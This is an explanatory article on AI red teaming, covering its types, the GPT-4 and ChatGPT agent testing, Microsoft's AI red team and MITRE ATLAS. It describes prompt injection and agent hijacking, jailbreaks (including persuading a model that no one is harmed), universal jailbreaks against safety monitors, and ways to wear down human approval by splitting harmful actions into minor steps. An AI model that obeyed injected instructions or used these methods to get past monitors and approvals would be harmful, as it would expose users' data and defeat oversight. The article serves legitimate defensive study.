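# Red teaming of AI systems: adversarial simulation, adversarial testing and capability testing

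## What AI red teaming is and the three kinds of test

In red teaming, people test a system by acting as someone who wants it to fail or cause harm. Developers, governments and security firms use the term for very different kinds of work on artificial intelligence. One team might try to steal a customer's files through a company's email assistant, another might coax a chatbot into hate speech, and another might measure whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Readers who know only that a company has red-teamed a model therefore know little about what the company was looking for.

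The term "red team" dates from the Cold War. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) traces it to the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed war games and simulations that the Pentagon used to evaluate strategic decisions. The red team, named for the colour of the Soviet Union, played against a blue team representing the United States. Computer security later adopted both terms for exercises in which a red team of skilled hackers attacks an organisation's network as a real intruder would, and the blue team, often without warning, has to detect and stop the attack.

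AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from computer security and now use it more loosely. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, described the change in 2023, after a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of people had signed up to test eight large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. The challenges, none of which required breaking into a system, ranged from getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem to making it reveal a fake credit card number. CSET noted that some experts found this closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming as security professionals know it. It also noted that a definition based on prompts leaves out the theft of models, the poisoning of training data and every AI system that is not a language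 model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an official definition broad enough to cover all of these. Its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, taken from NIST publication SP 800-218A, defines the term as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and adds that the work often takes place in a controlled environment and together with the developers. The definition does not mention an attacker. It gives the aim of the work but leaves the method open, which is sensible for a standards body but does not help anyone compare two results.

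### Three kinds of test

*AI Red Teaming explained* (b3rt0ll0, 2025), a blog post from Hack The Box, which trains security professionals, divides the field more finely into adversarial simulation, adversarial testing and capabilities testing.

An adversarial simulation plays out a whole attack, in several steps, on a product that includes an AI model. The red team decides who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do, and then acts as that attacker would. b3rt0ll0 gives the example of a criminal who tries to trick a bank's fraud-detection model while also phishing one of the bank's employees. Some steps, such as the phishing here, may have nothing to do with AI. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) explains that Google's AI red team regularly works with the company's conventional red team, because real attackers use whatever means they need, and an attack on a model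 may first require a foothold in an internal system. The team is allowed to attack only what Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. It uses synthetic accounts as the victims and logs its actions so that it can later compare them with what the blue team noticed.

Adversarial testing is narrower. The tester picks one rule that a model or component should follow, such as a ban on weapons advice, and tries to make it break that rule. A safeguard is anything that stops people from misusing a capable model, such as training that teaches the model to refuse, filters on its input and output, or checks on user accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An AI agent is a model that can act, for instance by opening web pages or sending email. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads as it works,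 and those instructions turn the agent against its user. Testers can try a prompt injection by itself, as an adversarial test, or use it as one step of a simulation. *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, Google's guide for developers, derives the tests from written policy. Under this approach, every prohibited use should have a safeguard, and testers test the ways those safeguards could fail.

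Capability testing examines what harm a model could do or help a person do. b3rt0ll0's examples are writing a new variant of malware, giving tips on building a weapon, persuading somebody to do something harmful, and self-replication. Refusals would hide what the model can do, so testers usually switch the safeguards off. They also work on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through tools, prompting and enough computing power. Sam (2024), in *Three Distinct Categories Of AI Red Teaming*, a post for the security firm HiddenLayer, cites draft NIST guidance to explain why: attackers will almost certainly give a model a code interpreter, a search engine and a command prompt, and a model that fails a task alone may complete it with them. AI companies compare the results with a safety threshold, a capability level set in advance at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards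 or hold back the model.

Two of these three definitions are older than the Hack The Box post and probably come from Google. Fabian and Crisp wrote in 2023 that "red teaming" at Google generally meant end-to-end adversarial simulation, while adversarial testing was "more atomic" and suited the individual parts of a complex system. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues for DEF CON that year, compares the two side by side in wording very close to b3rt0ll0's, including the questions about who the attacker is and what goals and capabilities they have. Hack The Box built the course that its post advertises in collaboration with Google, which probably explains the resemblance. The Google slides have no column for capability testing. Sam had already counted capability testing as red teaming in 2024, but the combination of all three seems to be new in May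 2025.

| | Adversarial simulation | Adversarial testing | Capability testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Could this kind of attacker reach this goal against the product? | Can a tester make this model or component break this rule? | Could this model carry out, or help someone carry out, this dangerous task? |
| **Role of the AI** | Part of the target | The target | The instrument |
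| **Who plays the adversary** | A red team that imitates a chosen attacker, from a lone criminal to a state | Testers, or another model, writing hostile inputs | People who use the model for the harmful task, or the model working alone |
| **Safeguards** | On, with the product's other defences | On, since they are what is under test | Usually off |
| **Measure of success** | Whether the team reached the attacker's goal, and whether the defenders noticed | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, or uplift: how much better people do with the model than with other resources alone |
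| **What a failed attack shows** | This team did not get through by the routes it tried | These inputs did not work in this number of attempts | The model did not manage the task with the tools, prompting and budget it had |

The last row covers what readers of test reports most often get wrong. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks, however many, don't prove that there is none. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, called a red-teaming result a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions" and complained that people treat it as a guarantee.

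A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* explains to trainees that an attack may therefore fail on one attempt and succeed on another. Testers repeat their attacks for this reason and report an attack success rate, which Microsoft has built into its automated red-teaming tool. The rate can mean the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of targets broken within a stated number of attempts, and the two can differ greatly. If a jailbreak works one time in twenty and each try is independent, ten tries will all fail about 60 per cent of the time, and a hurried tester may then report that the safeguard held. An attacker who tries a hundred times has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

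An adversarial test can also fail for more than one reason. A model that gives no useful answer to a question about weapons may have refused, or it may not know the answer. CSET proposed that an exercise meant to test a model's defences should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the same model. If the unguarded version also gives no useful answer, the test provides no evidence about the safeguard. In capability testing, weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. If the test questions have leaked into the training data, as Sam points out, the model will look more dangerous than it is.

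### Target or instrument

Checking the AI system's role clears up most confusion between the kinds of test. The system is part of the target in a simulation and the tool in a capability test.

When a model attacks a cyber range, a simulated computer network that researchers build to carry out and measure attacks, the exercise is a capability test. It resembles an adversarial simulation because the attack has many steps and a definite goal, but the finding is about the model rather than the security of the network, which was built to be open to attack. The reverse case is an email agent that obeys a hidden instruction and forwards its user's files. Although the agent does the harmful act, it is the target, because the attacker succeeded by defeating the product and the owner learns how well the product resists attack.

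When an AI does the tester's job, the role of the AI under study determines the kind of test. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from an association of leading AI companies, includes an experiment by Google DeepMind on a chat version of its Gopher model. A second language model wrote questions, the chat model answered them, and an automated scorer picked out the harmful answers. Together, the various methods of writing questions produced about 500,000 that drew offensive replies, and the questions did as well as or better than ones people had written in earlier work. This was adversarial testing because the researchers were studying the model that answered the questions and used the other model to attack it.

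### Rival divisions

Others divide the field differently. Sam complained in 2024 that the term was doing "triple duty" and named three activities, only one of which matches a category in the table. The first is attacking deployed models, which includes bypassing a model, tampering with its files, copying it through a long series of queries, jailbreaks and prompt injections. This category covers both adversarial simulation and adversarial testing. The second is evaluating the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Sam frames this as a question of uplift, meaning how much more harm a bad actor could do with full access to the model than with the internet and textbooks alone.

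The remaining category is the attempted theft of model weights, the numbers that encode everything a model has learned in training. Here a conventional red team attacks an AI company's networks, staff and buildings. Hack The Box would class this as an adversarial simulation, but Sam has a good reason for treating it separately. Refusal training is stored in the weights, and someone who holds a copy can remove it quickly and cheaply, so a thief gets the model's full capabilities. That is a strong argument for running capability tests with the safeguards off. A company also needs the results of those tests to judge how heavily to guard its weights, because they show what a thief could do with the model. Fabian and Rosenblatt also treat weight theft as an exception. They write that a model in isolation is generally not an attractive target unless the attacker wants to steal the weights, and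 that the vast majority of AI-related security problems appear only once a product gives the model access to sensitive information and the ability to act.

Microsoft teaches a different set of three. Microsoft's *Introduction to AI security testing*, a course for beginners, includes a unit on them, and Microsoft's *The three categories of AI red teaming* calls them "flavors":

- Full stack red teaming looks for security weaknesses across the whole system, from the developer's environment to the hosting infrastructure.
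- Adversarial machine learning attacks the model's own way of processing data, for example with small changes to a road sign that make a self-driving car misread it.
- Prompt injection uses crafted prompts to make a language model leak data or spread misinformation.

*AIRT Wrapped* (Bryan, 2024), a talk by a lead of Microsoft's AI red team, showed the same flavors on a diagram of a system's layers and noted the skills each one requires. The flavors therefore classify attacks by where they enter the system and the skills they require, whereas Hack The Box classified tests by what the tester wants to find out. A single adversarial simulation could use all three flavors. None of them is a capability test, although Microsoft's course material says that red teaming a base model helps to scope its capabilities. Microsoft's list also uses "prompt injection" to cover prompts that the user types,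 which includes much of what other authors call jailbreaking.

### Red teaming, elicitation and the missing adversary

The boundary around capability testing causes the most trouble in practice. CSET called the distinction between red teaming and capability elicitation "particularly unclear" and observed that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Participants in its workshop, who came from universities, government and companies, acknowledged that there were no best practices for red teaming AI.

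One of the Frontier Model Forum's case studies shows how easily this happens. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who assessed whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic taught the experts how to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the monitoring that applies to public users. The case study calls this "adversarial testing", but by the definitions above it was a capability test. The experts used jailbreaks to elicit the model's capabilities, not to measure how hard its safeguards were to break. The label matters because a reader who confuses the two kinds of test could take a low rate of successful jailbreaks as evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or assume that a high capability score describes the public product, which has safeguards.

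Most people at the workshop agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods. CSET noted in a footnote that some red-teamers and researchers disagree, because the term now includes safety testing in which nobody emulates an adversary. Microsoft's practice lends this view some support. When its team tested the new Bing, it looked at what a malicious user could force out of the system and also at harmful content that might appear in ordinary use. A tester who thinks only like an attacker may well miss the failures that occur in ordinary use.

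The dissenters are right about how people use the term, and NIST's definition supports them. Even in capability testing, the adversary is often a hypothetical future user, and nobody attacks the model. But when the term is used this broadly, "red teaming" becomes another word for testing. CSET warned in 2023 that a legal requirement to red-team would then be wide open to interpretation. It seems better to keep the term for tests that start from someone's harmful purpose, whether or not anyone acts it out, and to call the rest safety testing.

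### The GPT-4 exercise of 2022–23

When OpenAI prepared GPT-4 for release, it addressed all three questions under the single name of red teaming. In August 2022 it began to recruit outside experts, 41 in all, from fields that included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. According to the Frontier Model Forum's account, they had access to early versions of the model and to versions with mitigations still in development. They could use the early versions to explore what the model was able to do in dangerous fields, and the later ones to try to get past the new safeguards. OpenAI ran several rounds as it added further layers of safeguards. The same experts were therefore doing both capability testing and adversarial testing.

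Microsoft did most of the testing of a complete product. It learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and built it into Bing Chat. More than 20 of its specialists first probed the model without any Microsoft mitigations, in an open-ended search for as many risks as possible. Microsoft also gave a small group of national-security specialists access. As Bing Chat matured, more than 50 specialists attacked the application in weekly sprints, with the mitigations in place. These sprints tested the search product rather than the model alone, but the Forum describes no particular attacker working through a scenario, so they were not a full adversarial simulation in Google's sense.

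OpenAI reduced the risk in many of the areas its experts had identified, but acknowledged that some risks remained and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation. Microsoft's team began its second round with a list of risks from the first and still found new ones serious enough to change its priorities. Many of the risks depended on the application around the model, so testing GPT-4 alone could not have revealed them.

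## ChatGPT agent in 2025: one product tested in three ways

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a language model with its own virtual computer, which it operated on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives examples of people asking it to brief them on upcoming client meetings, or to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. To do this, the model browsed websites, ran code and read any accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail. When a website needed a password, the user took over the browser, logged in and handed control back. The product is no longer available, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work.

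ChatGPT agent needed all three kinds of test. It read web pages written by strangers while it had access to the user's accounts, so anyone who took control of it could gain that access. It had to refuse to help with biological weapons, even when users tried to trick it. It could also search, read and combine many sources in a single task, which might make it more useful to a would-be weapon maker than earlier models.

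### What the model could do in biology

OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities against fixed levels set out in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, presents the evidence. Many of the tests used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests.

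The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, although even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40 per cent. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than the earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs, which was 42 per cent. OpenAI had previously published a score of 43 per cent on this test for o3, an earlier model from the same family, but that score fell when OpenAI did more to exclude answers the model could have found online.

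SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a clearer change. Eight of its staff tried the helpful-only version and judged it about as good as o3 on tasks that needed little research, but better on tasks that required finding and combining sources. On ten very hard questions that required finding and combining sources, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Ten questions is a small sample, and the comparison favours the agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Two virologists also spent about ten hours with the agent and found it easier than with earlier models to get background knowledge, experimental design and practical help from a single request.

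OpenAI then asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, and thought its knowledge came close to a specialist's. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, while novices would still lack practical skill and judgement. Some of the agent's mistakes could have wasted months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person.

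OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that a novice could make a weapon with the agent's help, but it treated the product as High as a precaution. Its earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and this one was somewhat better. OpenAI argued that each recent improvement might look minor, but that together they could take a model across the threshold. This reasoning seems right, because a company that waited for one decisive jump could miss its model crossing the threshold. The tests also gave only a lower bound on what the model could do.

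OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk as a precaution, without having established that the model can give novices meaningful help. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for this risk, but explained the label as meaning that the model can give such help. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The next month OpenAI took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5.

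### Whether the safeguards held

Once OpenAI assumed that the model might have dangerous capabilities, it needed evidence that the public could not use them. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High-capability model. If the model had known nothing useful about weapons, failing to refuse a request about them would have mattered much less.

OpenAI built the safeguards in layers. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and to withhold detailed practical advice on biology that people could use for either good or harmful purposes. A fast filter checked whether an exchange concerned biology. If it did, a slower monitoring model assessed whether the content was dangerous and could block it. OpenAI also scanned conversations for signs of misuse and banned offenders.

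OpenAI tested these layers separately, and each failed some of the time. On difficult prompts written by specialists, the trained model gave a safe response 87.9 per cent of the time. The fast filter caught 96 per cent of biology content, and the monitoring model caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set. If these rates applied to the same prompts and the layers failed independently, a little over 2 per cent of the specialists' prompts would produce an unsafe answer that was not caught. But attackers look for inputs that defeat several layers at once, so testers have to attack the whole system to learn how well it resists them.

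The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began this work in May 2025 by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI worried most about these because it expected that someone trying to cause severe harm would have to question the model over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be of little use to them.

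UK AISI had far more access than an ordinary attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance on biological misuse and helpful-only models. It could also read the reasoning the monitoring model wrote before each verdict, which helped it find weaknesses faster. OpenAI turned off some safeguards during testing so that the institute could attack one part at a time, and disabled the system that bans accounts. The helpful-only models also made it possible to run the comparison CSET had proposed, against an unguarded model.

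UK AISI attacked the safeguards over four rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The early tests used o3 and an older set of safeguards. The institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the system card, and promised to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The work continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. By September, the institute had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports on the two products combined, according to OpenAI.

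Some of these weaknesses were universal jailbreaks against the monitors, which the institute found by hand and with automated attacks. Others were faults in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without setting off the monitors. Someone who tested only the monitors could easily have missed these faults. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by training its filters further.

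According to OpenAI, UK AISI found that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Near the end of the work, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably be banned before finding one. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the deep access but gives no results. The institute did not observe any bans because OpenAI had turned them off. OpenAI provides some separate evidence that bans work. When it put two days of other red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process, the process flagged every active tester for review, and staff banned them all. OpenAI does not report whether those testers were trying to avoid notice.

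Other testers attacked the safeguards with less inside knowledge. Sixteen people with PhDs relevant to biosafety used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface and submitted 179 findings, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three vulnerabilities, each bypassing some layers of the safeguards but not all. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

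OpenAI also checked whether novices could get useful help from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place. People without a background in biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing abrin, a toxin, or anthrax. They could use search engines for one quiz and had ChatGPT agent available for the other. The average score on abrin was 44.7 per cent without the agent and 50.5 per cent with it. On anthrax, the average was 37.8 per cent without the agent and 36.9 per cent with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations and did not find one. A smaller benefit, such as the nearly six-point difference on abrin, could still be real.

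Like a capability test, the quiz compares people with and without the model, but the safeguards were on, so the result applies only to the guarded product. The same novices might have scored much higher with the helpful-only version or a working jailbreak. The seven experts' high ratings apply only to the version they tested, which the public could not use.

### Hijacking the agent

Another danger was that someone might take over a user's agent. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for ways to do this. OpenAI gave its team early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped them understand how the system was built. They later attacked the released product.

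The team found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities of the kind that affect ordinary software. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

The team at first thought that security measures built into the product made these flaws impossible to exploit. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. OpenAI has not published the steps, but presumably the hijacked agent could exploit the flaws because it was already inside the system. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI describes repeated rounds of testing with UK AISI, but no retest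 of this fix.

The success rate comes from OpenAI alone. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements but gives no figures. The rate is only a rough guide because OpenAI does not report how many attempts the team made, but one in two is high enough to be dangerous.

Of the tests on ChatGPT agent, this one came closest to an adversarial simulation, because CAISI chained several steps to reach a goal a real attacker would have. But OpenAI mentions no defending team, so the exercise did not measure whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

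Narrower tests would probably have missed it. OpenAI had already tested how well the model resisted prompt injections. In one set of cases, the attack tried to make the agent fetch sensitive information and send it out. The model resisted 67 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the o3 version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI browsing agent. That was a warning, but the tests examined the model without the product's other defences, so they could not have revealed a flaw in the software around it. A conventional security team might have found the two software flaws and dismissed them as harmless, as CAISI first did.

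Tests of the model's own hacking ability would not have helped find the flaws either, because a model that is poor at breaking into networks can still be easy to hijack. OpenAI tried the agent on two cyber ranges, and it completed neither unless testers gave it part of the solution. OpenAI placed it below the High level for cybersecurity. CAISI used the agent itself to help find the flaws.

### How testers, versions and access shape the findings

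Eight months before the launch, OpenAI had described how it makes these choices. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with the possible harm: what could go wrong, for whom, and who might cause it. The answers help determine which testers to recruit. For the image generator DALL-E 3, for example, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more than the scientific and security expertise that OpenAI had sought for GPT-4. CAISI's attack required knowledge of both conventional security and AI agents, and its team included people with each.

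Testers also have to adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. When CAISI tried new attacks written for the upgraded model, the success rate rose dramatically, so testers who had only repeated the old attacks would have overestimated its resistance.

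The version that testers receive matters as much as who they are. Ahmad and colleagues describe four kinds of access, and testers used something close to each of them on ChatGPT agent:

| Version | What testers can learn | Example from ChatGPT agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do | SecureBio and the seven experts used a helpful-only version | The results do not show how safe the public product is |
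| Before release, with some safeguards | Which defences need work | UK AISI began with o3 and an older set of safeguards | The final product may behave differently |
| Before release, with safeguards on the model and the system | How well the layers work together | The 16 specialists and the novices used a pre-release web interface | Account bans and other enforcement may be missing |
| After release | How the real product holds up | CAISI attacked the released agent | Any flaw already puts users at risk |

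Removing the safeguards does not always reveal a model's full ability. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a model that has not yet had its later training is harder to use and may seem less capable than it is. OpenAI dealt with this by training a helpful-only version. An unexpected change in the product could still distort the results. During SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on the affected questions, so those scores alone would have made the new product look less capable than the old model.

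Deeper access usually helps testers find more. Anthropic drew the same lesson from its work with CAISI and UK AISI, to which it gave models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Some of the weaknesses that UK AISI found would have been much harder for an outsider to find, so the number of weaknesses exaggerates the immediate danger. But if testers with deeper access find nothing, that is better evidence of safety than if people with only the public product find nothing.

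After the testing, the developer has to decide which findings count as problems. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI compares findings with its existing policies and sometimes has to write a new one. Of the 16 submissions that exceeded its risk thresholds for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product or its moderation, and decided on review that the others were allowed content. It did not publish how many were in each group. The final number of problems therefore depends partly on OpenAI's own rules. Ahmad and colleagues argue that red teaming in general needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find.

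Outsiders also could do little to check how well OpenAI protected the model from theft, which would bypass the safeguards that UK AISI had tested. OpenAI described its security measures in general terms. The week after the launch, *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard for High models. It added that the standard was too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove a claim to have met it.

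## Microsoft's AI red team: simulated attacks on complete products

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent worked because it combined two ordinary software flaws with a hijacked model. Microsoft has a permanent team that looks for such combinations, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works. When Microsoft set it up in 2018, the team mostly looked for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fooled older kinds of machine-learning model. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, which included both bare models and complete systems such as assistants and plugins. Not every operation was an adversarial simulation, because the team also tests models by themselves and sometimes plays an ordinary user who runs into harmful output by accident.

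### How the team describes an attack

The team breaks every attack down into the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the actor's methods, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. It describes the methods with three terms from computer security. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a way of completing that stage, such as scanning a network. The procedure is the list of steps needed to reproduce the attack.

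Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The assistant is the system, the scammer is the actor and prompt injection is the technique. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they process. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data. Recording the impact separately makes sense because the same model can be fairly harmless as a creative-writing assistant and much riskier when it summarises patients' records.

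Two of the team's case studies fit the scheme as follows:

| | Video service | Automated scam |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | An application that uses generative AI to process video | A leading language model |
| **Actor** | A hostile user | A scammer |
| **Techniques** | Scanning the service, exploiting a part of it that faces the public, gaining higher privileges | Using the model through its normal interface, then jailbreaking it |
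| **Weakness** | An outdated video component | Insufficient safety training |
| **Impact** | Unauthorised access to internal resources | A victim loses money or has their identity stolen |

In the video case, the testers first scanned the services that the application used. They found an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, with a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Because the server is inside the company's network, other machines there may answer requests that they would refuse from the internet. The testers uploaded a specially made video file and checked the response for details of internal resources. An attacker could potentially have used this access to gain higher privileges.

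The attack did not depend on the AI model, so better refusal training would not have prevented it. All three techniques in the case study come from ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional attacks kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The developers also used conventional fixes, updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment from which it could not reach the network.

Newer products have the same problem. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the red team's account of another year of work, cites OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents released in January 2026. An audit shortly after the launch found 512 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords or access keys.

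In the scam case, the testers jailbroke the model simply by assuring it in the prompt that nobody would be harmed. They also added information about persuasion tactics, then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a natural conversation with a victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and do not report how often the system persuaded anyone, so the loss of money in the table is a harm they predicted but did not measure. Because the model was the scammer's tool, the exercise also had much in common with a capability test.

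### Why a chain can succeed when its parts pass

In another operation, the team used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to find out which internal functions the system could call. It then hid instructions in outside content, which made the model write a script that ran those functions. When the script ran, it sent out a user's private data.

The damage came from the connection between the parts, which let a stranger's text become a running program with access to private data. Someone who tested the parts separately might have found little to worry about, because learning a few function names does no harm by itself, writing scripts is a normal task for a model, and the component that ran the code was meant to do so. Microsoft made the related point in 2026 that an ordinary chatbot revealing its instructions mainly causes embarrassment, but when an agent reveals its tools and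 approval rules, an attacker no longer has to guess how to exploit it. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on this kind of information, which the testers often got just by asking.

Human approval can fail in the same way. Many agents have to ask a person before they take a risky step, and in its year of testing Microsoft found that this check was the most consistently exploited weakness. Sometimes the testers wore people down with repeated requests, and sometimes they split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. For example, an agent might ask to search for invoices, then to copy them into one file, and then to share the file with a contractor. A busy user might approve each request without noticing that the company's accounts are going to a stranger. Several of the team's attacks needed no human action after the user had started the agent.

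The harm from an attack can also come later. An attacker can plant information early in a long session that biases the agent's later decisions, without any single step setting off an alarm. If the agent has a lasting memory, one successful injection can affect later sessions too. A tester who starts each trial with a fresh agent would miss this. To detect these attacks, a system must analyze the whole session, which most of the systems Microsoft tested could not do.

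Microsoft therefore recommends defences that cover the links between components. An approval system should break a compound action into its parts before asking the user to approve it, and should describe what the tools will do instead of repeating the agent's account. When one agent delegates work to another, each should have to prove its identity. Microsoft doesn't report how well these measures worked when its team attacked them.

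### Planning a simulation

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to the routes that could lead to it. A team that starts with a favourite attack may end up demonstrating something unimportant. Some routes won't work because the system lacks the abilities they require. For example, a small model may be unable to read base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits, in which case hiding instructions in it would waste testers' time.

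Choosing which attacker to simulate narrows the plan further. Much academic research concerns attacks that compute a harmful input from a model's internal calculations, which usually requires full access to the model. Real criminals tend to use simpler methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a phishing detector, whose creators had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. The red team wrote the prompts for its three-step attack by hand, and it recommends trying simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them.

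The testers and the system's owners also have to agree on how far the exercise may go. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) distinguishes three depths of testing. A vulnerability assessment lists known weaknesses without exploiting them. A penetration test exploits weaknesses in selected components, within limits everyone has agreed on beforehand. A full red team engagement is an adversarial simulation and may include deceiving staff or entering buildings.

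Penetration testers usually work on a copy of the system so that they do not corrupt the live model or expose users' data. The trade-off for a full simulation is that a copy probably doesn't have the staff and monitoring that would have to catch a real intruder. One way to test the real system without putting customers at risk is to use synthetic accounts as victims, as Google does.

After an exercise, the red team's findings should go to the developers, who can repair the design, and the defenders, who can improve detection. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Because a fix can introduce a new weakness, Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair over a single exercise before release.

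### MITRE ATLAS

Red teams need a common vocabulary to learn from one another's attacks. ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, organised by tactic and technique like ATT&CK. It grew out of a list that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020. Microsoft's red team labels its attacks with codes from both catalogues where it can. For instance, the jailbreak in the scam case has an ATLAS code, so another team can look up the technique, examples of its use and possible defences.

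The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives a later count of 170 techniques and 57 case studies, although its figure for techniques probably includes sub-techniques. MITRE now also grades each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for example, means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. A team with a limited budget can use the grades to concentrate on methods that have been used outside the laboratory.

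*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes MITRE's step from cataloguing attacks on AI to re-enacting them. Companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped MITRE write its first playbooks for imitating these attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Users can choose which model to attack, and MITRE plans to build the code into Caldera, its tool for emulating attackers.

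ATLAS can also help defenders see where attacks overlap. After OpenClaw's launch, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on it to the catalogue and identified "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. Blocking one of these could stop several attacks at once. But ATLAS lists only known techniques, so a red team that only worked through the list would find no new ones. The list also does not show which techniques will combine well against a particular product.

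### Simulated theft of model weights

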